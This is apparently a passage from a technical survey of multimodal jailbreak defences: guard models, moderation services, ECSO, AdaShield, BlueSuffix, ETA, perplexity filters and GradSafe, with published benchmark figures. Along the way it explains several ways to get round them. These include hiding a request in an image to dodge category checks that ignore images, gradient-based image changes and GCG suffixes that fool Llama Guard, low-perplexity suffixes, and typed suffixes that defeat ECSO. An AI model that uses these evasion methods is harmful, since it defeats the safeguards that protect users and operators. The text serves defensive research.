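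Precision would also be lower in ordinary use, where harmful content is rare. Chi and colleagues' figures imply that about 30% of the replies in their test were harmful. If only 100 of every 100,000 replies were harmful, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would flag about 92 harmful replies and 1,600 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 96% to about 5%.

A guard model that accepts images may not be able to judge an image by itself. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to judge conversations about images, and Chi and colleagues warn against using it as an image classifier. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues tested it on three image-only datasets, it labeled every image safe.

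A guard model that accepts images can check them only if the software around it passes them on. *Llama Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, covers a tool for running the text-only Llama Guard 3 models. The tool leaves out Llama Guard 4, partly because the tool's checking function accepts only text.

### Harm that needs both the image and the text

The reader could send a photograph of the novel's cast list with the gardener's name circled and type "Is it this one?" Neither the photograph nor the question breaks the shop's rule on its own, but by sending them together the reader is asking whether the gardener is the murderer.

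| | Cast list, gardener circled | Menu, soup circled |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it this one?" | Asks for the murderer | Harmless |
| "How do I pronounce this?" | Harmless | Harmless |

If the shop checks text and image separately and blocks whatever either check flags, it can't get all four cases right. To stop the forbidden question, it would have to flag either the text, which also blocks the question about soup, or the image, which also blocks the question about pronunciation. If it instead blocked only requests that both checks flag, a reader could get an openly forbidden question through by attaching a photo of a flower.

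Zhu, Wen and colleagues give a more serious example, in which the words "I want to fly" accompany a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. The words could be about a holiday and the picture about the view, but the combination suggests a risk of suicide. The researchers also describe a video of police on patrol with a question about how to overcome obstacles.

A guard has to process both parts together to notice this. Llama Guard 4 does so, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Even then, the combination may be ambiguous. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects without saying which one. They think this ambiguity is why Llama Guard 3 Vision did worse on prompts than on replies, and they recommend judging the reply in these cases. The reply usually shows how the model interpreted the question, unless it is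 a bare "Yes" that makes sense only alongside the prompt.

### Which categories hosted services check

A company that doesn't want to run its own guard model can send content to a hosted moderation service. OpenAI's service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. It accepts text and images, but fewer than half of the categories apply to images, according to OpenAI's documentation. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced the model behind the service, which is based on GPT-4o. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety had four categories when Inan and colleagues described it in 2023, and it could check either text or images.

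| Service | Harm category | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Harassment; threatening harassment | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Hate; threatening hate | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Illicit acts; violent illicit acts | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Sexual content involving minors | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Self-harm; intent to self-harm; instructions for self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sexual content | Yes | Yes |
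| OpenAI | Violence; graphic violence | Yes | Yes |
| Azure (2023) | Hate and fairness; sexual; violence; self-harm | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's moderation service doesn't check images for illicit acts, so a user can avoid that check by putting a request in an image. For example, OpenAI lists "how to shoplift" as text that belongs in this category, but if a user writes those words on a card and sends only a photograph of it, the service returns a score of 0 for illicit acts. A developer who reads only the scores could mistake this for a clean result, though the service also lists which kinds of input each score covers. For images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI has a separate classifier that only approved organizations can use.

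Harmful combinations of text and image have the same problem. The score for illicit acts ignores the image, so "how do I buy this" should get the same score whether the photograph shows a bicycle or an illegal weapon.

OpenAI's service doesn't classify audio. If a developer streams replies to users, the scores arrive only after each reply is complete, too late to stop anyone from reading it. OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, and it advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor are similar services. Support for images may cover only some categories, so a developer choosing among these services should check each category separately.

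### Guards for text, images, video and audio

Two recent projects each train one guard for all four modalities. Zhu, Wen and colleagues released OmniGuard in December 2025, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the other guard in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model that already accepts all four kinds of input, and trained versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Like Llama Guard, OmniGuard reads only inputs and outputs. It is unrelated to OMNIGUARD, a detector from May 2025 that reads the protected model's activations and therefore needs white-box access.

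OmniGuard's training set has more than 210,000 examples. A larger model was given the correct label for each example and wrote an explanation of it, and OmniGuard learned to produce the label, the categories violated and the explanation. Compared with training on labels alone, adding explanations raised average F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the modality. The explanations made more difference for harm that depends on combined inputs, where training on labels alone made the guard worse than the original Qwen model on two of three benchmarks, while training with explanations improved it on all three. However, producing explanations makes the guard slower.

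GuardReasoner-Omni, trained on 181,000 examples, also writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Zhu, Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to shorten that reasoning. For an answer in the right format, the reward is

R = A − C,

where A is 0.5 for a correct verdict on the prompt plus 0.5 for a correct verdict on the reply. C is a penalty for length, which applies only if both verdicts are correct and the answer is longer than 250 tokens. In that case C = 0.4 · tanh((L − 250) / 250), where L is the length in tokens. A fully correct answer of 500 tokens earns about 0.70, while an answer with one wrong verdict earns 0.5 however short it is. The penalty can never reach 0.4, so the guard never gains by giving up a correct verdict to save words. For the larger version, this cut the average answer from about 280 tokens to 177, with almost no change in F1.

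The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, for the larger version of each guard.

| Input | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni, prompts | GuardReasoner-Omni, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77 | 82 | 75 |
| Images | 75 | 92 | 71 |
| Video | 81 | 81 | Not tested |
| Audio | 66 | 86 | 88 |

The two projects used different benchmarks, so the table doesn't show which guard is better. GuardReasoner-Omni's averages for images, video and audio also include inputs that come with text, and they give more weight to larger datasets. Nearly half of the image examples come from one dataset, SPA-VL, on which the guard scored 99.6% after training on other examples from it. On the three image-only datasets, its simple average is 76%, compared with 75% for an earlier text-and-image guard from the same line of work. The improvement from the earlier guard's 74.4% to GuardReasoner-Omni's 92.6% on HoliSafe,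 a set of combined images and text that was not in the training data, is more convincing.

OmniGuard's results need a similar adjustment, since most of its single-modality tests came from the same datasets as its training examples. Two tests came from other datasets. OmniGuard had the best score on one, a video benchmark, but scored slightly below GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 on the other, OpenAI's text dataset.

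The audio averages combine very different results. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni can evidently recognize a harmful request when someone speaks it clearly, but they're much less reliable on MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech. OmniGuard scored 88% on written prompts read aloud by a speech synthesizer, but only 44% on MuTox. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 45% on MuTox and nearly 100% on two other audio datasets, where a general model not trained as a guard also scored 99.8%. Developers have also built guards specifically for speech, such as VoiceShield.

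Safety training seems to carry over from one modality to another. Zhu, Wen and colleagues retrained OmniGuard four times, leaving out one modality each time. On the missing modality, F1 fell by 1.5 to 3.4 points for text, images and video, and rose slightly for audio. The original Qwen model could already interpret all four kinds of input, so the guard only had to apply what it had learned about harm to the missing one. This is encouraging for developers who have few labeled examples of harmful video or speech.

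### Where specialized guards do better

On several tests, guards made for one kind of input still beat general guards, which cover every modality. The table uses the larger version of each general guard. Qwen3Guard is Alibaba's text guard, shown here in the looser of its two settings, and SafeWatch is a video guard.

| Test | Measure | General guard | Specialized guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's image dataset | F1 | OmniGuard, 73.5% | LlavaGuard, 79.6% |
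| Text prompts, nine datasets | F1 | GuardReasoner-Omni, 82.0% | Qwen3Guard, 84.2% |
| Replies to text prompts, five datasets | F1 | GuardReasoner-Omni, 75.0% | Qwen3Guard, 76.3% |
| Surveillance video of crimes | Accuracy | GuardReasoner-Omni, 89.7% | SafeWatch, 96.4% |
| Genuine and debunked online videos | Accuracy | GuardReasoner-Omni, 57.4% | SafeWatch, 79.8% |

The gaps for text are small. LlavaGuard was tested on its own dataset, which gives it an advantage. The gaps for video are larger, although GuardReasoner-Omni was slightly more accurate than SafeWatch on a third video dataset. A service that receives only text has little reason to choose a general guard. A service that receives every type of input could run several specialized guards, but it would still need a way to judge the inputs together.

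Video is difficult partly because a guard can't examine every frame in detail. To test Llama Guard 4 on video, Zhu, Liu and colleagues gave it 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and flagged the video if the guard flagged any of them. This can miss harm that depends on the order of events, such as a demonstration of how to assemble a dangerous device in which no single frame looks harmful. GuardReasoner-Omni processes the frames as a sequence, but in training it received only one frame per second, up to 128 frames, each with at most about 50,000 pixels, which is one thirty-second of the limit for a still image. If the reader of the detective novel holds up a handwritten question for half a second, the question may fall between two sampled frames or be too small to read. The protected model could still read it if it samples the video more often or at a higher resolution.

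Several of these benchmarks also measure something other than resistance to jailbreaks. The surveillance dataset tests whether a guard recognizes footage of a crime, but a shop owner might upload such footage to ask for help writing a police report. Conversely, a video of someone calmly holding up a forbidden question contains no violence, so high scores on violent footage are weak evidence of how a guard would handle it.

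### Attacks on the guard itself

Anyone can download Llama Guard's weights, so an attacker can compute its gradients and search for inputs that it labels safe. Chi and colleagues tried this on Llama Guard 3 Vision, using 100 harmful conversations with images and 100 with only text. For images, they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a "safe" verdict more likely. In the version with slight changes, no color value moved by more than 8 out of 255. For text, they used GCG suffixes.

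| What the attacker changed | What the guard judged | Harmful items labeled safe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, slightly | Prompt | 21% | 70% |
| Image, slightly | Reply | 6% | 22% |
| Image, without limit | Reply | 6% | 27% |
| Suffix on the prompt | Prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Suffix on the prompt | Reply | 16% | 30% |
| Suffix on the reply | Reply | 16% | 75% |

When the guard judges prompts, it offers little protection against an attacker who has its weights. It is harder to fool when it judges replies, because the attacker controls the prompt but not what the protected model writes. To add a suffix to the reply, the attacker would have to make the protected model produce the harmful answer and then repeat the suffix exactly. The tests also gave the attacker the harmful reply in advance, but a service that blocked the reply would not reveal it. Chi and colleagues therefore consider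 the results an upper limit on the guard's vulnerability, and recommend checking both prompts and replies.

A real attack would also have to work on the protected model. A company can make attacks harder still by keeping its guard private, so that the attacker has to rely on transfer from a public guard.

### Filters that the user can leave out

On a hosted service, the company runs both the model and the guard, so users can't reach the model without going through the guard. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the guard out, so Meta's release of Llama Guard only helps developers who want a filter. Meta's license for Llama 4 requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which is a legal restriction rather than a technical one.

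Some developers build the guard into the model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues compared their guard with SafeQwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with a built-in classifier for harmful images. Building it in means developers can't forget to add the filter, but anyone who has the weights can remove the classifier or ignore its output.

Whether a user can remove a guard depends on who controls the computer it runs on, not on whether the model's weights are public. If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own server behind Llama Guard, its customers can't turn the guard off, just as Claude users can't turn off Anthropic's classifiers. But customers can download the same model, run it at home without the guard, and ask who the murderer is, so the guard only stops the shop's copy from revealing it. If a company keeps its model's weights secret, readers can't run their own copy, so they have to get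 past the guard or find a different model that can reveal the ending.

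## ECSO: turning an image into text so that text safety training applies

A company may have no guard that can read images, but its model may still refuse harmful requests typed as text. ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") relies on those refusals. If the model's answer to a question about an image looks harmful, ECSO has the model describe the image in words, then answer the question again using the description instead of the image.

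*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from an experiment on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. Four of the five open vision-language models tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time when the picture was attached, while all five did so nearly 100% of the time without it. The presence of a picture alone therefore seems to have weakened the models' refusals.

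Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) offer some evidence about the cause in *ETA*, where they replaced each image vector with the nearest vector in the model's word table. On a set of harmful requests with images, the share of unsafe answers fell from 46% to 39% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, and from 41% to 25% on the 13-billion-parameter version. They conclude that the distance between image and word vectors is the main cause. But the replacement destroys much of the picture, so the models may have understood some requests less well.

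### How ECSO works

1. The model answers the question about the image as usual.
2. A second query gives the model the question, the answer and the image, and asks whether the answer is harmful. If the model replies "no", the user gets the first answer.
3. If the model replies "yes", a third query asks it to describe the image. This query includes the user's question, so that the description covers what the question is about.
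4. A fourth query contains the question and the description but no image, and tells the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way". The user gets this answer.

Each step is an ordinary query, so the defender doesn't need to retrain the model or read its activations, gradients or token probabilities. A company could run ECSO on a hosted model, although Gou and colleagues tested it only on open ones. The service has to hold back the first answer until the check finishes.

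Because ECSO checks the model's answer before removing the image, most harmless questions keep their image. However, ECSO does nothing if the model labels its own harmful answer harmless. Gou and colleagues tested the check with five models on 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful. The models classified between 87% and 97% correctly. When given only the question and the image, their accuracy fell to between 61% and 90%. The test was probably easier than real use, because the harmless answers came from ordinary picture questions and the harmful ones from attack benchmarks.

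### Harmless answers before and after

The main test used MM-SafetyBench, in which the typed question is usually harmless and the picture contains the harmful part. In the version shown here, each picture combines a generated image with a written phrase. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people checked its judgments. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers, averaged over eight categories such as fraud and hate speech. The last column gives the percentage for the same requests sent as typed text.

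| Model | Image, no defense | Image, ECSO | Text only, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8 | 86.4 | 81.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 47.8 | 85.3 | 80.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 43.9 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.5 | 83.4 | 92.1 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 54.0 | 78.5 | 86.2 |

The paper gives LLaVA's average without a defense as 32.1%, but its figures for the eight categories average 48.8%, which is consistent with the reported gain of 37.6 points. On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA's harmless rate by 71.3 points, to 91.8%.

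It is less clear how much of this gain comes from removing the image. When Gou and colleagues kept the image in the last query alongside the description, LLaVA's harmless rate on VLSafe was 85.6%, so most of the gain on that benchmark came from other parts of the procedure, such as the instruction to be harmless. They report that keeping the image lowered the harmless rate more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image carries the harmful content.

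A service could skip the description and refuse whenever the check returns "yes". This would be at least as safe, since a fixed refusal never contains anything harmful. The description mainly helps people whose harmless questions the check flags by mistake. Gou and colleagues compared the two options on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, and LLaVA scored 64.2% with the description and 63.8% with the fixed refusal. On this evidence, most of the safety comes from the self-check, and translating the image into text recovers a little usefulness.

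These 2024 results come from small models that are now several generations old. Some later models were trained to refuse harmful pictures directly, which leaves less for ECSO to fix. Ding and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision, which had this training, gave unsafe answers to 7% of one set of harmful image requests, compared with 46% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But Llama 3.2 Vision still gave unsafe answers to 42% of harmful requests written inside a picture, so the weakness that ECSO targets remained in late 2024.

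### What a description keeps and loses

Suppose the detective novel opens with a floor plan of the manor. The reader writes "Who is the murderer?" in the margin, photographs the page and types "Please answer my note." The model names the gardener. The shop has reworded the self-check to cover its rule about the murderer, so the check flags this answer. The model then describes the photograph as "a floor plan with a handwritten note asking who the murderer is". The last query contains the forbidden question as plain text, and the model declines.

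Converting an image to text preserves writing well if the model can read it, but preserves other details only if the description mentions them. The check might also flag some harmless questions about the same page.

| Harmless question | What the answer depends on | Description written for this question | General description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the title of the plan?" | Writing | Probably includes it | May include it |
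| "Which room is left of the library?" | Position | Probably includes it | Probably leaves it out |
| "Which staircase is slightly wider?" | Fine spatial detail | May get it wrong | Leaves it out |

Gou and colleagues give a similar example with a picture of two elephants. The model answered correctly from a description written for the question, which mentioned where each elephant stood, but incorrectly from a general description that omitted this. On MMBench, ShareGPT4V scored 66.5% without ECSO, 66.1% with ECSO using descriptions written for the question, and 65.8% with ECSO using general ones. The differences are small because the check flagged only about 4% of the questions. A service that converted every image would lose far more accuracy. Transcribing speech similarly loses information.

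An attacker may also alter the pixels so that the model misreads the photograph. If the model writes in its description that the note asks for the number of rooms, the reader gets a useless but harmless answer. Altered pixels are more dangerous if they make the model write "the gardener did it" in the description, because the last query then contains the secret. Gou and colleagues show one example in which an altered image made MiniGPT-4 write hateful text instead of a description, though the model still refused at the last step. In another of their examples, the picture contained a numbered list with blank items, and the model filled in the blanks in its description.

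The self-check is exposed in the same way, because by default the model sees the image while it judges the answer. Gou and colleagues found that the check worked about as well without the image, so a defender could leave the image out.

### Weaknesses that remain after translation

Turning an image into text can only help if the model refuses the request as text. MM-SafetyBench has five further categories, including financial advice and political lobbying, in which a safe answer must decline to give an opinion or include a disclaimer. Gou and colleagues left these out of their main results because the models did badly on them even without images. Qwen-VL-Chat gave safe answers to 10.6% of the typed requests. With images, ECSO raised its rate of safe answers only from 6.6% to 8.1%. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that ECSO relies heavily on the language model's ability to recognize and refuse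 harmful requests.

Jailbreaks in the typed text are a more serious problem, because ECSO copies the user's question into the last query unchanged. Ding and colleagues tested this with a typed suffix that asks the model to begin its answer by agreeing. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that were unsafe. ETA is Ding and colleagues' own method.

| Request | No defense | ECSO | ETA |
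|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text in a picture | 58.6 | 37.4 | 7.8 |
| Harmful text in a picture, typed suffix | 62.0 | 59.0 | 22.6 |
| Altered image, typed suffix | 97.5 | 95.0 | 22.5 |
| Typed text only | 10.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Typed text only, with suffix | 98.9 | 90.2 | 2.3 |

ECSO seems to fail here because the suffix works without an image. In the last two rows, the suffix raised the unsafe rate from 11% to 99% on text alone, so removing the image could not restore the refusals. The self-check must also have missed many harmful answers, or the last query must have produced new ones. ECSO did better on some other models, such as InternLM-XComposer-2.5, where it cut the unsafe rate for typed requests with a suffix from 37% to 11%. The researchers who ran these tests have a competing method, but they used the same requests and automatic judge for both methods.

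Gou and colleagues suggest combining ECSO with further training. They trained LLaVA on ECSO's safe answers, which raised its harmless rate on MM-SafetyBench to 81.4% without any extra queries. Running ECSO on the retrained model raised the rate to 90.1%, compared with 86.4% for ECSO on the original model. This combination requires the ability to change the model's weights.

ECSO uses two queries for a request that passes the check and four for one that doesn't. If the check flags 1% of harmless requests, those requests take an average of 2.02 queries. On MMBench, where answers are short, Ding and colleagues found that ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average response time from 0.23 to 0.48 seconds. They also found larger losses of accuracy than Gou and colleagues did. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.8 points on MMBench, compared with the 0.4 points that Gou and colleagues had reported, and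 the 13-billion-parameter model lost 1.9.

### Which parts of AdaShield, BlueSuffix and ETA need which access

Three other defenses from about the same time keep the image instead of replacing it with text. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) adds a safety instruction to the request. *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cleans the image and rewrites the text before the model receives them. ETA ("Evaluating Then Aligning") checks the image and the answer, and guides the model through a new answer if both look unsafe. None of the three needs the protected model's weights or gradients, but some of their parts use the internals of a helper model.

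| Component | What it needs from the protected model | What it needs from a helper model |
|---|---|---|
| AdaShield: fixed instruction | Text input | Nothing |
| AdaShield: writing more instructions in advance | Inputs and outputs | A language model's outputs |
| AdaShield: choosing an instruction | Text input | CLIP's vectors for text and images |
| BlueSuffix: image cleaning | Image input | A diffusion model that the defender runs |
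| BlueSuffix: text rewriting | Text input | Outputs of GPT-4o or Llama 3 |
| BlueSuffix: suffix generator | Inputs, plus outputs during training | GPT-2's weights and gradients during training |
| ETA: image check | Nothing | CLIP's vectors for text and images |
| ETA: answer check | Outputs | A reward model's score |
| ETA: new answer | Control over how it writes the reply | CLIP's vectors and the reward model's score |

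AdaShield's fixed instruction tells the model to examine the image for harmful text or objects, consider it alongside the question, reply "I am sorry" if the content is harmful, and otherwise carry out the request. The method adds no extra queries. On MM-SafetyBench images, it cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 68% to 21%, according to a GPT-based judge. It stopped every attack on MiniGPT-v2 but also cut that model's score on a general visual test from 14.8 to 1.4, leaving it nearly useless.

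The adaptive version of AdaShield uses a second language model to write and revise instructions for different kinds of harm until the protected model refuses a small set of training requests. For each new request, CLIP finds the most similar training request, and AdaShield adds the instruction that worked for it. If nothing is similar enough, it adds no instruction, so an unfamiliar kind of attack may get no defense. This version lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA to 15% and brought MiniGPT-v2's visual score back to 13.9.

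*MMJ-Bench* (2024) found a smaller difference between the two versions in a separate test. Across six open models, the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from about 22% to 3.5% with the fixed instruction and 2% with the adaptive version. AdaShield remains a point of comparison in newer work, including *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) and *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-turn conversations. Wang, Liu and colleagues designed AdaShield to defend against harmful text and objects in pictures, and they say it doesn't cover images with adversarially altered pixels.

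BlueSuffix does address altered pixels. It adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove it, which tends to erase small adversarial changes. A language model rewrites the question, and a small GPT-2 model adds a suffix meant to help the protected model recognize harm. To train GPT-2, Zhao and colleagues sent its suffixes to LLaVA with harmful requests and had a judge give each answer R = 1 if it was harmless and 0 otherwise. They maximized the average of

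R − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the suffix generator, π₀ is the original GPT-2, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them and β sets how strongly the training penalizes drift from the original. The protected model can therefore stay closed, but the defender needs full access to GPT-2. The generator reads only the rewritten question when it writes a suffix. The image influenced it only through LLaVA's answers in training, so it can't tailor a suffix to what a new image shows.

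Against an attack that alters both image and text, BlueSuffix reduced the success rate from 61% to 4.7% on LLaVA and from 41% to 0.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a hosted Google model whose answers weren't used in training. A safety instruction alone reduced the rate on Gemini to 2.2%, so most of the gain there didn't require the rest of the system. When the attacker knew the defense and ran the attack again on cleaned inputs, the rate on LLaVA rose only to 5.6%. As described, this attacker didn't search for an image that would stay harmful after another round of cleaning, which would be a harder test.

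LLaVA's share of satisfactory answers to harmless requests fell from 81.6% to 78.0%. Zhao and colleagues paired questions from a text-only benchmark with unrelated images, so the result shows little about whether cleaning removes details that a question depends on, such as small print on a floor plan.

ETA needs the most control over the protected model. Its image check uses CLIP to compare the image with a sentence that lists kinds of unsafe content, and flags the image if their similarity is at least 0.16. Its answer check uses a reward model, which learned from human preferences to score replies. If both checks flag the request, ETA makes the model begin again with a fixed opening such as "As an AI assistant," and then generates five candidates for each sentence. It keeps the candidate with the highest score,

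S = α · U + H,

where H is the reward model's score for the answer so far, U is CLIP's similarity between the image and the new sentence, and α is 0 for the first sentence and 1/i for sentence i. H favors safe answers, while U favors answers that are about the picture.

On one benchmark, the fixed opening alone reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 46% to 31%, and adding the choice between sentences reduced them to 17%. Ding and colleagues found that with the opening alone, the model often began with a refusal and then continued with "However" and a harmful answer. On MMBench, ETA took 0.28 seconds per response, less than ECSO, because it rarely had to rewrite answers to harmless questions.

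ETA never reads the model's activations, but to run it on a hosted model, a company would still need an interface that lets it write the start of a reply and have the model continue from there. ETA also acts only when both checks flag a problem, so if CLIP rates a picture as harmless, the user gets the original answer however low the reward model scores it. Ding and colleagues chose the CLIP threshold using everyday photographs and pictures from MM-SafetyBench, which tend to show or spell out something harmful. CLIP might not rate a floor plan with a short note in the margin as unsafe.

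## Perplexity filters, GradSafe and Gradient Cuff: detectors that use token probabilities or gradients

Some detectors can identify jailbreaks from values that a language model computes but that users normally never see. Perplexity filters use token probabilities, GradSafe uses gradients, and Gradient Cuff estimates a gradient by sampling many replies. The three need very different access to the protected model, and only perplexity filters are easy to run in front of a hosted model.

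### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If the last token is so odd that its probability is only 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 11.

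A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, so it suits GCG's gibberish suffixes. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the filter against such suffixes on five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let those requests through when they had no suffix. It caught at least 99% of the prompts with a suffix.

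They also tried a windowed version, which checks each stretch of ten tokens separately so that a long ordinary passage can't hide a short suffix. If 180 ordinary tokens have an average −log p of 3 and 20 gibberish tokens average 9, the whole prompt averages 3.6, but a window inside the suffix still averages 9.

Harmless text can also be hard to predict. On ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter blocked 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%, with a high of 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to refuse outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defense. Code, web addresses and mathematics are likely to cause false alarms, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that a single typing error raises GPT-2's perplexity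 from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Alon and Kamfonas found so many false positives in 2023 that they trained a small classifier on both perplexity and prompt length, according to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024).

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that are both effective and easy to predict. When Jain and colleagues gave low perplexity a weight of 0.1 in the attacker's objective, nearly all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Higher weights made the attack ineffective. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker. The windowed filter let through 32% of these shorter suffixes, and the attack succeeded 52% of the time without a filter.

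But attackers have little reason to fight the filter this way, because fluent jailbreaks already pass it. The reader's roundabout question about the murderer, for example, is an ordinary sentence. In the Gemini tests, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable text. Wang and colleagues found that it caught 38% of GCG prompts aimed at Llama 3 and none of the prompts from eight other attacks. The GCG figure may be lower than in the Gemini tests because they based their threshold on the single most unusual prompt in a different set of requests.

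The token probabilities can come from any language model, including a small one that the defender runs. Wang and colleagues used Llama 2 to filter prompts for Llama 3. A business that uses a hosted model could also filter prompts this way before sending them, since the filter needs only the prompt's text and doesn't generate a reply.

Perplexity can't be computed for an image in a typical vision-language model, because the model predicts only text and assigns no probabilities to the image's vectors. Models such as Chameleon turn images into discrete tokens and could assign probabilities to those. Even then, a photograph of a neatly written question would not have unusually high perplexity, and it isn't clear that an altered photograph would.

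Jain and colleagues also expected any such filter to be easier to evade with images than with text, because an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts but has to change text by whole tokens. They note that attackers had already broken detectors meant to protect image classifiers from altered images, even when the detectors' weights were secret.

### SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding uses token probabilities to change the reply rather than to screen the prompt. The defender trains a copy of the protected model on harmful requests paired with refusals. While the protected model writes its reply, SafeDecoding combines both models' next-token probabilities, so tokens that begin a refusal become more likely and tokens that begin a harmful answer become less likely. The defender must therefore be able to change, not just read, the probabilities before the model picks each token.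 *SafeDecoding* (2024) reports that the attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 100% to 4% for GCG and from 88% to 4% for PAIR. But *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) found that Vicuna with SafeDecoding refused 28% of harmless queries, compared with 8% for Llama 2.

### How GradSafe compares gradients

GradSafe, which Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, proposed, asks how the model's weights would have to change for it to comply. It pairs the prompt with the one-word reply "Sure" and computes the loss

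L = −log p("Sure" | prompt).

The gradient of this loss has one number for each weight. For a harmful prompt, making "Sure" more likely means undoing some of the model's safety training. Xie and colleagues therefore expected the gradients for certain weights to be similar across harmful prompts and to differ from those for harmless prompts.

1. Take two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, pair each with "Sure", and compute the four gradients.
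2. Cut the gradients into slices, one for each row and each column of the model's weight matrices. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has about 2.5 million slices.
3. Average the two harmful gradients. This gives a reference gradient for each slice.
4. In each slice, compute the cosine similarity between every prompt's gradient and the reference. Keep the slice if the average for the harmful prompts exceeds the average for the harmless ones by more than 1. Xie and colleagues call the weights in these slices safety-critical parameters.
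5. For a new prompt, compute the gradient for "Sure" and its similarity to the reference in every slice kept. Flag the prompt if the average is above 0.25.

If the harmful prompts have an average similarity of 0.9 in some slice and the harmless ones average −0.2, the gap is 1.1 and GradSafe keeps the slice. A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the gap can exceed 1 only if the harmless gradients point away from the reference on average. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns had a gap above 1.

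To compute a gradient, the defender runs the model forward to get the probability of "Sure", then works backward from the loss through the layers. This backward pass uses each layer's weights and activations, so it isn't possible through an interface that returns only text or probabilities. Xie and colleagues could not run GradSafe on GPT-4 because they had no access to its gradients. GradSafe doesn't change the weights or need the model to write an answer.

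The gradients also don't have to come from the protected model. Xie and colleagues used Llama 2 like a guard model, to classify prompts from public datasets. The shop could run GradSafe on its own copy of Llama 2 and forward only the unflagged prompts to a hosted model. The score would then indicate whether a prompt looks harmful based on Llama 2's gradients, but not whether the hosted model would answer it.

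The original tests used ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.604 | 0.779 |

With the threshold at 0.25, GradSafe caught 95% of the harmful prompts in XSTest and, judging from its reported precision, flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. On ToxicChat it caught 67%, and about a quarter of the prompts it flagged were harmless. These are good results for a method that learns from four prompts. But XSTest consists of short, simple prompts and only some of the prompts in ToxicChat are jailbreaks, so the tests mostly measured how well GradSafe recognizes undisguised harmful requests.

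Other experiments support the idea behind the method. On a version of Llama 2 without safety training, the XSTest score fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" barely changed the score, but replacing it with "I", which signals neither compliance nor refusal, lowered it to 0.687. Using the whole gradient instead of the selected slices lowered the ToxicChat score from 0.755 to 0.633. Results also varied somewhat with the choice of harmful reference prompts. Random pairs from a pool of ten averaged 0.911 on XSTest, with a standard deviation of 0.042.

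A second version of GradSafe trains a simple classifier on the similarities, so that some slices count more than others. It raised the ToxicChat score to 0.816, but it needs labeled examples. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that publishing the code might help people develop adaptive attacks, but did not test any such attacks.

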